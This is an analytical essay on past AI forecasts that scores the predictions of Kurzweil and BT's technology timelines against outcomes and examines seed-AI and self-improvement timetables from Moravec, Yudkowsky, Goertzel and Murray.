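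Kurzweil predicted that by 2019, computers would be hidden in walls, furniture, clothing and bodies. People would see three-dimensional images through glasses and contact lenses, and would mostly use gestures and speech to control computers. Some would begin to have relationships with automated personalities "as companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers". There would be frequent reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under strict conditions. Life expectancy would exceed 100. Computing power equal to a human brain's would cost $4,000 in 1999 dollars according to his chapter on 2019, or $1,000 according to the timeline at the end of the book.

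In 2029, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand human brains, and computers would connect directly to the nervous system. Machines would routinely pass the Turing test, although people would still argue about whether they matched the full range of human intelligence. Machines would claim to be conscious, and most people would accept the claim. People would increasingly discuss the legal rights of computers and what counts as being human.

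By 2099, human and machine thinking would have merged, leaving no clear distinction between people and computers. Most conscious beings would have no permanent body. People who existed as software would far outnumber those who still thought with neurons, and life expectancy would no longer be a meaningful concept for intelligent beings.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecasts about machine consciousness and rights remain open until the end of that year, and some could more easily prove wrong than others. A one-line program can print "I am conscious", so a machine's claim to be conscious means little by itself, but a survey could show whether most people accept it. Some discussion of machine rights was almost certain, since Moravec had already written about votes for robots six years before the book came out. Kurzweil did not forecast that any parliament would grant machines rights by 2029.

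### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil had to explain why the price of computing would keep falling after engineers reached the limits of the silicon chip. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) answered with the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that basic measures of information technology, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, follow predictable exponential curves. Engineers use the latest machines to design the next ones, so each advance speeds up the next. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. This slowdown puts pressure on researchers to find a replacement, which starts another S-curve. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced transistors. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology in a series that began with the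 machines that processed the 1890 US census.

Kurzweil limited his law of accelerating returns to information technologies. He wrote that critics who ask why razors haven't gone from four blades to eight miss the point, because razors aren't an information technology, at least not yet. But he thought medicine was becoming one, now that biologists could read genes as data.

Kurzweil claimed that growth in computing power per dollar is "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. In ordinary exponential growth, the doubling time stays fixed, at two years for example. His forecast dates depend on this acceleration. He predicted that computing power equal to one human brain would cost $4,000 in 2019, and that the equivalent of a thousand brains would cost $1,000 in 2029. That is a 4,000-fold increase in computing power per dollar over ten years, or a doubling every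 ten months.

The programmer Dan Luu (2022), in *futurist predictions*, objected to how Kurzweil fitted this curve. Luu argued that including an old data point from before silicon chips bent the fitted line upwards at the recent end. Progress did speed up for a while in those years, because chip companies were racing to beat a published industry schedule, but engineers knew that this couldn't last and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the old gains in speed. Luu remembered this as ordinary undergraduate material, but someone who looked only at the shape of the curve would have missed it.

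Luu also cited life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

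In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil settled on two dates. By 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, and he had a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The singularity would follow in 2045. He derived that year from hardware:

- One brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion people together perform about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second.
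- If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, it will add a billion times that much, or 10³⁵, every year.
- The machines built in one year will therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains today.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the second line. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead, those doublings take 66 years and the date moves to 2086. Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whereas Good and Moravec changed their dates as they came closer.

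Kurzweil's curve failed its nearest test, in 2019. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his forecast of 20 million billion calculations a second with an Apple iMac Pro that managed 11 trillion and cost over $10,000, well above the forecast price. The post puts the shortfall at a factor of about 1,000, but its figures give about 1,800. Graphics cards came closer on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, but still fell far short.

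### How people have scored the forecasts

Kurzweil was the first to score the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book. In early 2010 he told a blogger that there were 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. By October he counted 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

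Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, wanted scores from people with no stake in the answer. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer judged all 172 and everyone judged at least ten, for a total of 531 judgments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 58 undecided, 73 weakly false and 172 false. Users of a volunteering site called Youtopia also scored the statements, more harshly, but they did not take them in random order, so their figures deserve less trust.

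In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 34 people who took part, 24 judged every statement, and the group made 3,078 judgments in total. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Scoring | Forecast year | Statements | Right or nearly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
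|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil's own, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia users | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The five 2019 statements that all the scorers agreed were false were about virtual reality or convincing artificial touch. One of the two best-rated statements was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The other, a good forecast to make in 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made.

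Most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42% must come from differences in how they interpreted the predictions or in what they believed about the world. Leniency about dates explains little of it, because he still scores 78% without the 12 predictions he called essentially correct. Undecided judgments don't explain it either, because counting all of them in his favor would raise the volunteers' figure only to 53%.

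Kurzweil defended some of his predictions by interpreting their wording in ways that favoured him. He had written that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he read "computer" broadly enough to count phones in pockets and music players clipped to sleeves. He was stricter about the wording of his prediction on displays that project images into the eye. He argued that he had never said they would be common, so a few products were enough. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, but the science journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, cited a market survey that expected them to reach only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015.

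Rennie also showed a problem with reading forecasts loosely. In February 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to build into clothing and the surroundings. If smartphones count, the forecast had already come true when he made it, since people could buy a Treo or a BlackBerry in 2002. Under the rule that the event must happen after publication, the loose reading scores no better than the strict one.

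The score also depends on how predictions are counted. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats these as two statements, so the forecast scores one out of two. Someone who treats them as a single prediction, with every part required to hold, would score it zero. This may partly explain why Luu, who scored Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, arrived at 7%. Outside assessors can also get the facts wrong. Translation apps for phones went on sale during 2009, and a volunteer unaware of them would have marked the translation forecast too harshly.

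Whether 42% is a good score depends on how surprising the statements were, and nobody recorded in 1999 what other informed people expected. Armstrong thought it respectable for such specific forecasts, and judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair for the 2009 forecasts. The drop to 24% for 2019 is harder to excuse, although some of those forecasts have since come true. A 2020 commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts about hardware and biology had done badly, while those about software, such as speech recognition, live captions and widespread neural networks, had done much better. This pattern counts against his method, which was supposed to be strongest on hardware.

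### Whether hardware brings the software with it

Every date in these timetables assumes that the software will be ready soon after the hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". His best evidence was the long period when AI seemed to make no progress. From 1960 to 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers had shrinking budgets and kept using machines of about 1 MIPS. When their computers improved in the 1990s, their programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

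In a skeptical reply to Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems needed so much computing. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much knowledge a program had. Progress on the first group that follows improvements in hardware is therefore no evidence about the second. Hanson also asked why, if computing power is what counts, the field should not dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

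Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers cost $100,000 a year each, and so do their workstations, which start at 100 MIPS. The price of computing halves every year, so the workstations reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and give each a $10-million-a-year supercomputer, those machines reach the same power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model still left out how many trials were needed and how fast people and machines could run them. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap. Nobody believes that, so the date must depend on something besides the price of computing.

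Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware is useless without software to match, and that writing this software would first require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. In their view, that understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. Allen and Greaves called the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake". They also denied that the law of accelerating returns was a law, since past trends can stop.

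Kurzweil replied that software had improved even faster than hardware in some fields. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold gain, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes without its repetition. The planning example doesn't quite meet Allen's objection, because programmers knew exactly what a correct production plan was and only had to find it faster, whereas in 2011 nobody could have said what a program for general intelligence should compute.

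The large models that companies have trained since 2020 are strong evidence against Allen and Greaves on one point. Engineers built programs that write, translate, code and do advanced mathematics without first acquiring a scientific theory of the mind. The programs learned these skills through a fairly general method, using enormous amounts of text and computing power. Moravec correctly expected learning to take over from hand-written programs as computers grew more powerful.

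The models don't show that the price of computing is a sound basis for dating AI, though. Kurzweil expected researchers to get the software largely by scanning and copying the brain, and they didn't. They also needed ideas that no hardware trend could date, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Hanson was also partly right about knowledge. The programs did need a vast amount of it, but they could learn it from the internet, so nobody had to write it in by hand.

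The $1,000 threshold turned out to be the wrong one. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A machine with the power Moravec estimated for a human brain would have needed about a century to do that. OpenAI used a large, expensive cluster, which Moravec had thought nobody would devote to one artificial human. Yet in the same 1998 paper he described how firms would train programs on big computers at the factory and then copy them, so that each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. If a million customers share the cost of training, a company can afford to spend millions of dollars on it. Spending $1 million on a machine instead of $1,000 gets the same computing power ten doublings sooner, which is 15 years at Moravec's 18-month rate.

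## Timetables based on software that rewrites itself, from Murray to Yudkowsky

Moravec and Kurzweil expected the software to follow once computers were cheap enough. From the 1990s, a few authors instead planned to start by writing one program, at first much less intelligent than a person, that would improve its own code until it was much more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a program a seed AI. This idea shortens the timetable because people would only have to write the first version.

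### What a program needs in order to rewrite itself

Any program can read its own source code, and a few lines of script can change it. Improving it requires a model of the code, a way to propose changes, a test of whether a change helps, and gains that do not run out.

The program needs a model because source code does not include the reasons behind it. A line that waits half a second before retrying looks wasteful, but deleting it may cause a failure that appears only when the network is busy. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) pointed out that what holds a program together usually exists only in the programmer's mind, or at best in notes written for people. He wanted to explain to the seed AI every level of its own design, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the whole.

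A program that rewrites itself needs a better way to propose changes than blind search. Suppose an improvement means altering ten lines, each with a hundred plausible alternatives. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer trying a million every second would need about three million years to test them all. Yudkowsky argued that if a search through all possible designs would work in theory, a self-modifying mind that understood search should be able to innovate in practice. But knowing which few changes are worth trying is most of what makes a good programmer, so the program needs much of that skill before it starts.

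A new version is easy to test if the aim is speed, since it should give the same answers in less time, but much harder to test if the aim is intelligence. Yudkowsky proposed measuring "better thinking" by how well the AI represents, predicts and manipulates reality. If a change raised the success rate on difficult problems from 50% to 51%, each version would have to attempt about 20,000 problems before the difference stood out clearly from chance. At one problem a day, each version would need 55 years, unless many copies worked at once.

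An optimizing compiler shows how self-improvement can stop. It translates source code into fast machine code, and it can translate its own source code. The new copy runs faster but produces the same output as the old one, so when it translates itself again, the machine code is identical and the improvement ends after one round. In Good's feedback loop, this is the case where *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, is zero.

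Yudkowsky was aware of this problem. In one stage of his plan, AIs around the world would share the improvements they found, and he worried that they might collect all the "easy wins" in the first two days.

### The series that adds up to four years

Yudkowsky's first timetable was about faster hardware, and it did not involve a program rewriting its code. Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced an essay called *Staring Into the Singularity* in November of that year. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes its central argument at length. Computer performance doubles every two years while people do the research, and computers match human beings in around 2035. From then on, computers do the research:

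1. They take two years to double the speed of computers.
2. They now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year.
3. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on.

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing power becomes infinite four years after computers match their designers. After *n* doublings, speed has grown by a factor of S = 2ⁿ and t = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. Combining the two gives S = 4/(4 − t), so dS/dt = S²/4. Growth in proportion to the square also produced the infinity in Solomonoff's model.

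Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic, because it assumed that the machines would only think faster and not better. In other respects it was very optimistic. It assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, and that thinking is the only thing that takes time. By the eleventh doubling, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in 17 hours. Small changes to these assumptions matter a great deal:

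| Assumption | First four doublings, in years | When speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes the same amount of thought | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | After 4 years |
| Each takes 50% more thought than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | After 8 years |
| Each takes twice as much thought as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| Same amount of thought, plus three months to build the chips | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 | Never |

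In the last row, the doubling time approaches three months, so speed eventually grows sixteenfold every year. That would still transform the world, but the curve never becomes vertical.

Readers on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, objected immediately. Lorrey (1996) quotes Robin Hanson replying that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Lorrey only corrected the doubling time to 18 months, which would shorten the four years to three. Leitl (1996) denied that computers were still doubling, because memory was hardly getting faster. He was wrong about computing as a whole, which kept getting cheaper for decades, although memory has lagged behind processors ever since.

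Hanson returned to the argument in 1998. He wrote that if the speed of progress depends on how much thinking goes into hardware research, that speed should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers over the previous fifty years. He believed it had not, though he asked whether anyone had the figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

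Yudkowsky could have answered that faster researchers are more useful than extra ones. Two people often duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, while one person who thinks twice as fast does neither. So Hanson's evidence about numbers of people doesn't show what would happen with faster minds. But a faster mind would still have to wait for experiments and factories, and the series includes no time for either.

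A later edition of the essay, which Papworth quotes on her blog, replaces 2035 with 2021. With a two-year doubling time, moving the date 14 years earlier is equivalent to dividing the required computing power by 128. The 2021 forecast scores "not met" whether that was the year when computers would match people, which put the infinity in 2025, or the year of the singularity itself. The window for the 2035 version is still open.

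Yudkowsky later abandoned this line of argument and wrote that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady doubling in the power of chips. Software that rewrites itself avoids the worst problem with the series, because a program can install a new version of itself in seconds without waiting for a factory.

### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* is a schedule for building a seed AI. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, though he did not think these were the most likely dates. He chose them because he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) to make possible a war that could destroy humanity, and he wanted the AI built first.

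Yudkowsky started from the seed AI and worked backwards to something programmers could begin at once. The resulting plan has fourteen stages, most of which belong to one of two projects: Flare, a programming language in which programs carry notes about their own meaning, and Aicore, a general framework for AI programs.

| Stages | What they would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero and Flare One | First a partial version of the language, then a complete one |
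| Aicore One | An AI framework with at least as much ability to modify itself as Eurisko |
| Parallel computing | Programs that can use many processors at once |
| Flare Two and Aicore Two | AI as part of the programming language, and a rewritten framework |
| Planetary AI Pool | A shared store of what separate AIs have learned |
| Scalable software | Programs that get better, as well as faster, on bigger computers |
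| Self-optimizing compiler | An AI that can read and improve all of its own code |
| Adaptive hardware | Chips with thousands of processors, which the compiler can use fully |
| Aicore Three | Modules that learn to work together without human help |
| Ubiquitous AI | Ordinary programming by telling an AI what you want (optional) |
| Elisson | The seed AI |
| Transcendence | An intelligence greater than any human's |

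Yudkowsky gave dates only for the early stages and called them wild guesses. He hoped to release Flare Zero within a year of handing it to a team, and to have Aicore One doing something impressive in two or three years. He thought businesses would start using it in the fourth year, which would set off an "AI gold rush" and leave six years for everything else.

Yudkowsky thought that one team could not afford to build a mind, so he wanted to give the framework away and let an industry grow around it that would pay for the research. He expected AI to make money first by helping programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply, which was a good forecast of where AI would find paying customers. He thought source code was the natural environment for a machine intelligence, and he compared human programmers to blind painters.

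The plan is weakest just before its end. Yudkowsky doubted that Aicore Three would start an intelligence explosion, even though it could improve its own code. He thought it would lack a "spark of creativity" and so would produce a beautifully optimized version of the same design, as a compiler does. He planned to add the spark in Elisson, the seed AI, but did not explain how, although everything in the last two stages depends on it.

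He expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. He reasoned that a program near the human level would be a much better programmer than one slightly below it, and cited the "historical fact" that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, long before computers existed, so this comparison is at best a guess about brains. He thought a superintelligent AI could develop working nanotechnology in a couple of days with laboratory equipment kept in the institute's basement.

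After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the plan calling much of it obsolete. Under the new plan, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages, probably without an industry or an open-source project. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources, and he kept the old plan as a fallback.

The shorter version was harder to check because the note does not describe the three stages and removes the intermediate products that outsiders could have tested. It also conflicts with the original plan, in which Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on realistic funding. If he was right, the revision made success less likely.

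The 2010 target was not met. Flare, which existed only as notes when Yudkowsky wrote the plan, never came into general use. The target was based on a forecast of when the weapons he was racing against would arrive, and that forecast also failed, since nobody has built them.

Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This clearly withdrew the dates, but people had already read them, so they stay in the record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes a pattern of dramatic and overconfident predictions guiding each stage of his career. Its author later acknowledged having picked the examples that came to mind first, which were negative. A commenter replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. Neither point justifies the 2010 target, but both are good reasons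 not to judge Yudkowsky's later arguments by it.

### Webmind

Webmind was a much larger project. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and some friends founded the company in 1997, and at its peak 50 scientists and engineers on four continents worked on its AI. They had written a large part of the code when the company failed in March 2001.

A month later, *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) gave a timetable that depended on finding new funding. The team would finish a first version in 18 to 24 months. Within another couple of years, the program would be able to rewrite its own source code, and its intelligence would then grow exponentially. If the funding had arrived immediately, the program would have begun rewriting itself in about 2005.

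Goertzel expected the first version to be much stupider than people overall, though better in some fields. It would hold conversations in simple English, make economic predictions from data and news, and adjust its own parameters after analysing its performance. Adjusting parameters is much easier than rewriting code. A program that can only adjust a chess engine's parameters can make the engine value bishops more highly, but it can't invent a new way to search for moves. Goertzel allowed about two years to get from adjusting parameters to rewriting code, and he did not say what would happen during that time.

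Goertzel later developed related designs, Novamente and OpenCog, but neither produced a program that set off exponential growth in its own intelligence by 2005 or for many years afterwards. His forecast depended on funding, however, so strictly it has not failed if the funding never came.

### Murray's AI Minds

Arthur T. Murray, an independent programmer who writes under the name Mentifex, claimed to have built a working artificial mind without a company or an institute. Mentifex, in *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, gives this history:

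- July 1993: he starts writing Mind.REXX on a Commodore Amiga home computer.
- Late 1994: the program has its "first thought".
- 1998: he rewrites it in Forth, a language often used to control telescopes and robots, and it becomes MindForth.
- 2001: he makes a version that runs in a web browser.
- 7 June 2006: he announces a breakthrough in how the program chooses words.
- 22 January 2008: he declares it "True AI".

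MindForth stores concepts and the links between them. An active concept activates those linked to it, and rules of grammar select a subject, then a verb, then an object. The breakthrough of 2006 changed how the program selects the object. If a user has typed "cows eat grass" and "cats eat fish", and the program begins a sentence with "cats eat", the verb alone could lead to either grass or fish. Murray made activity from the subject combine with activity from the verb, so that the program would choose fish.

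That was an improvement, but the program remained very limited. In early releases, users could add knowledge only by typing in one statement at a time. Each statement had a subject, a verb and an object, and could be negated. The program gradually lost old statements, and switching it off erased everything users had added. Murray acknowledged in the manual that its thinking was "very primitive indeed" and that the program was not yet very powerful.

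Whether the 2008 claim is true therefore depends on what "True AI" means. If it means AI that does most intellectual work about as well as people, MindForth fell far short. MindForth may qualify if the term means a program that forms sentences by following links between concepts, but researchers in the 1960s had already built programs that followed such links. As proof, Murray invited people to run the program and watch it think, which can't settle the question unless everyone first agrees on what counts as thinking.

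MindForth also could not rewrite itself, because it had no model of its own code and no way to propose or test a change. Murray treated changing a running program's source code as something that a more dynamic language than Forth would allow. But the language was probably not the obstacle, since a Forth program can add new definitions to itself while it runs. MindForth had no way to work out which definitions to add. All its improvements came from people, including another programmer, Frank Russo, whose version could send e-mail and browse the web.

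Murray believed that MindForth would lead to the singularity. In *What is your image of the future?* (Mentifex, 2011), he hoped it would give rise to an "AI Prosperity Engine" that would raise everyone's standard of living. He also feared that unscrupulous corporations might "steal the Singularity", or that MindForth might run amok and destroy everyone. One reader asked what the program's thinking and learning were based on. Another replied that the design had to include, from the start, protection against its running amok.

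The prosperity forecast is too vague to judge because Murray gave no date and did not say what the engine would produce, who would own it or how the benefits would reach people. Moravec, by comparison, had described how money would pass from robot companies through taxes to pensions. All the dates in the manual's history are for things Murray said he had already done, and the 2011 post contains no dated stages and no forecast of legal rights for AI.

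### Why the sequences stopped at the first stage

Lack of money explains part of this. Webmind ran out of it, and Yudkowsky did not have enough to create the industry he had planned. But Murray worked on his program for well over a decade and still had nothing that could take over from him. The larger problem was that most of the difficulty was in the first stage. A program that can choose and test good changes to a complicated AI system is already a capable programmer, and nobody knew how to write one.

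The systems of 2025 and 2026 that edit their own code got their programming skill differently, from language models trained on huge amounts of code written by people. That training takes far more computing power than any of these authors had. Goertzel wrote in 2001 that hardware was, for the first time, "barely adequate" for a comprehensive AI. The fastest supercomputer of that year, IBM's ASCI White, performed about 7 trillion operations a second and would have needed about 1,400 years to train GPT-3, which could write only short, simple programs. A far more efficient method may exist, but none of these authors found one.

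## British Telecom's technology timelines and how they fared

Unlike Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Murray, who were each trying to build the mind they forecast, BT's futurologists mostly collected forecasts of what other people would build. The best known of them was Ian Pearson, who began his career on missile systems in 1981 and became a full-time futurologist in 1991, as he recalled in *The Future is 30 Years Away* (2010). He and his colleagues included self-written software, AI degrees and AI rights in the same timelines as phones, cars and pensions.

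### How BT compiled the lists

Pearson (2000) argued in *Technology Timeline* that if we know how fast many technologies are developing, we can anticipate what will become possible and when. For the 2005 edition, Neild and Pearson used the web, magazines, newsletters, conversations with experts and the previous edition. A reader in the Straight Dope thread *Is the 'Technology Timeline Whitepaper' accurate?* had already complained that an earlier edition relied mainly on the one before it. An entry could therefore stay on the list for years without anyone re-estimating its date.

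The lists gave dates without reasons. In May 1998, Hal Finney, a programmer who posted on the Extropians mailing list, called this a shame because the dates looked "implausibly optimistic" to him.

Pearson did give reasons elsewhere. Rose (1997), in *Future Tech*, relayed a newspaper digest in which Pearson expected computers to be more intelligent and creative than people in 2015 because of advances in processing speed and memory. In June 2002 Finney quoted a longer version from Pearson's writings, which predicted that computers would match people in overall intelligence by 2015 and start designing their successors. Those would design better ones in turn, and by 2048 computers would be approaching the limits set by physics. The argument is similar to Moravec's for the period up to 2015 and to Good's for the period after it.

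BT and its clients used the lists for planning and to provoke discussion. Neild said in BT's launch announcement, *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), that they helped organisations design products for the world their customers would live in. Pearson wrote in *Future shock* that most of his customers were outside BT, from small academic groups to global companies. Companies also opened workshops with the timeline, and Neild's introduction to the 2005 edition invited readers to ask whether each entry was too early, too late, ludicrous or frightening. Outrageous entries help provoke that kind of discussion, such as yoghurt full of linked bacteria with a human IQ, forecast for the 2020s. Finney suspected that people wanted futurists to entertain them more than to inform them.

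BT did not say whether a date meant first appearance or wide use. Some entries in the 2005 list begin with "Most" or "Widespread use of", which suggests that the others need only a first appearance. The list predicted "Fully auto-piloted cars" in 2016–2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, so the forecast was right if it meant first appearance and wrong if it meant wide use. The scores below use first appearance, the more lenient reading.

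Pearson sometimes gave only an earliest date. The Kurzweil Library's *Inside the future* (2005) quotes him as saying that computers as smart as people were possible "any time after 2015". The 2005 edition also has an appendix of "wild cards", events that could happen at almost any time, which gives 2015 as the earliest date for self-aware machine intelligence. A forecast with only an earliest date can't be proved wrong by the event coming late, so the scores exclude the wild cards.

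### What changed between editions

BT published its first list in the early 1990s. Cerillion's *Back to the Future* (2025) revisits one from January 1995, in which Pearson and Peter Cochrane, later BT's head of research, made 200 predictions. The edition that AFCEA described is undated, but AFCEA's article puts 2020 about twenty years ahead, so the edition comes from around 2000.

The edition in which a machine takes a degree by 2013 dates from January 2002 or just before. Derbyshire reported it for the Daily Telegraph in *Robot stars 'will be the top earners by 2010'*, which the link in Molloy's *ROBOT* (2002) dates to 18 January 2002. The Straight Dope readers almost certainly saw the same edition, since nearly all the dates match.

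The reports give different dates for two exams. Derbyshire wrote that a machine would pass a GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at about 16, by 2006. *Peering into the future* (Wakefield, 2002), published by the BBC on the same day, gave 2010. Pearson told Wakefield that by 2006 a robot would be able to answer general questions it had not met before, which may be the source of Derbyshire's date. For the PhD, Derbyshire gave 2015 and the Straight Dope thread gives 2016.

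| Entry | January 2002 | August 2005 | Smallest delay that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers write most of their own software | 2005 | 2013–2017 | 8 years |
| Machines write most software | 2011 | 2013–2017 | 2 years |
| Highest-earning celebrity is synthetic | 2010 | 2011–2015 | 1 year |
| AI passes a GCSE | 2006 or 2010 | 2008–2012 | None, if 2010 is right |
| AI gains a degree | 2013 | 2013–2017 | None |
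| AI gains a PhD | 2015 or 2016 | 2020s | 4 years |
| AI wins a Nobel Prize | 2018 | 2020s | 2 years |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2017 | 2016–2020 | None |
| Electronic life gains basic rights | 2020 | 2016–2020 | None |
| Robots surpass people in body and mind | 2030 | 2030s | None |

The forecast closest to its due date was postponed the most. Around 2000, AFCEA reported that computers would probably write their own software within five years. In August 2005, when that period had nearly ended, Neild and Pearson put the event another eight to twelve years away. Virtual reality in the living room was also postponed, from 1999 in the 1995 list to 2011–2015 in the 2005 list.

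The list from around 2000 forecast that expert systems would surpass human learning and logic by 2010. The 2005 edition moved the date to 2015 and lowered the standard to surpassing the average human.

The predicted date for legal rights was still many years away, so no one had yet had to revise it. In 2000, Pearson wrote that synthetic life forms "may even have legal rights" by 2020. By 2002 the forecast no longer included "may", and the 2005 list gave a range of 2016 to 2020.

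In the 2002 edition, a machine earned a PhD and won a Nobel Prize before electronic life had any rights, but the 2005 edition put the rights first. If lawmakers were supposed to grant rights because of what machines could do, delaying the PhD should have delayed the rights too. Neild and Pearson gave no reason for the new order, and probably nobody checked the entries against one another. The 2005 edition also put robots mentally superior to people in the 2030s, but robots with "strong AI", which usually means intelligence like a person's, in the 2040s.

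### Fifteen entries scored

The 2005 edition has more than sixty entries under artificial intelligence and artificial life, many of them about toys and pets. The table covers thirteen of the others, plus two AI entries from elsewhere in the list, on translation and driverless cars. The verdicts are as of October 2026.

| Entry in the 2005 edition | Window | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
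| Chatbots that 95% of people can't tell from humans | 2006–2010 | Language models now often pass as human in short chats, but the entry gives no length or conditions | Too vague to judge |
| Portable translator for simple conversation | 2008–2012 | Phone apps that translate speech went on sale in 2009 | Met in its window |
| AI passes a GCSE | 2008–2012 | Language models could pass papers at this level by about 2023 | Met late |
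| AI passes an A level | 2011–2015 | The same models could pass many of these papers too | Met late |
| Highest-earning celebrity is synthetic | 2011–2015 | Human stars still earn far more | Not met |
| People start to notice AI as a cause of redundancy | 2013–2017 | In January 2017 newspapers reported that a Japanese insurer was replacing 34 staff with an AI system | Met in its window |
| AI gains a degree | 2013–2017 | Models can pass many university exams, but no university is known to have awarded one a degree on the same terms as a student | Not met |
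| Computers write most of their own software | 2013–2017 | People still wrote nearly all source code in 2017, though language models now write much of the new code at some companies | Not met |
| Fully auto-piloted cars | 2016–2020 | Waymo's public service began in October 2020 | Met in its window |
| Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | 2016–2020 | The answer depends on what counts as knowledge | Too vague to judge |
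| Electronic life form given basic rights | 2016–2020 | Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot in 2017 but spelled out no rights | Not met |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | No parliament has seated one | Not met |
| AI gains a PhD | 2020s | A Chinese academy has reportedly admitted a robot as a doctoral student | Window still open |
| AI wins a Nobel Prize | 2020s | People won prizes in 2024 for work on and with AI | Window still open |
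| AI entities given the vote | 2020s | No country has done this | Window still open |

The forecast periods for twelve of the fifteen entries have ended. Of those twelve, three came true on time, two came true late, five have not come true and two are too vague to judge. A different selection of fifteen entries would give a different total, and the three successes all benefit from counting a technology as having arrived when it first appears.

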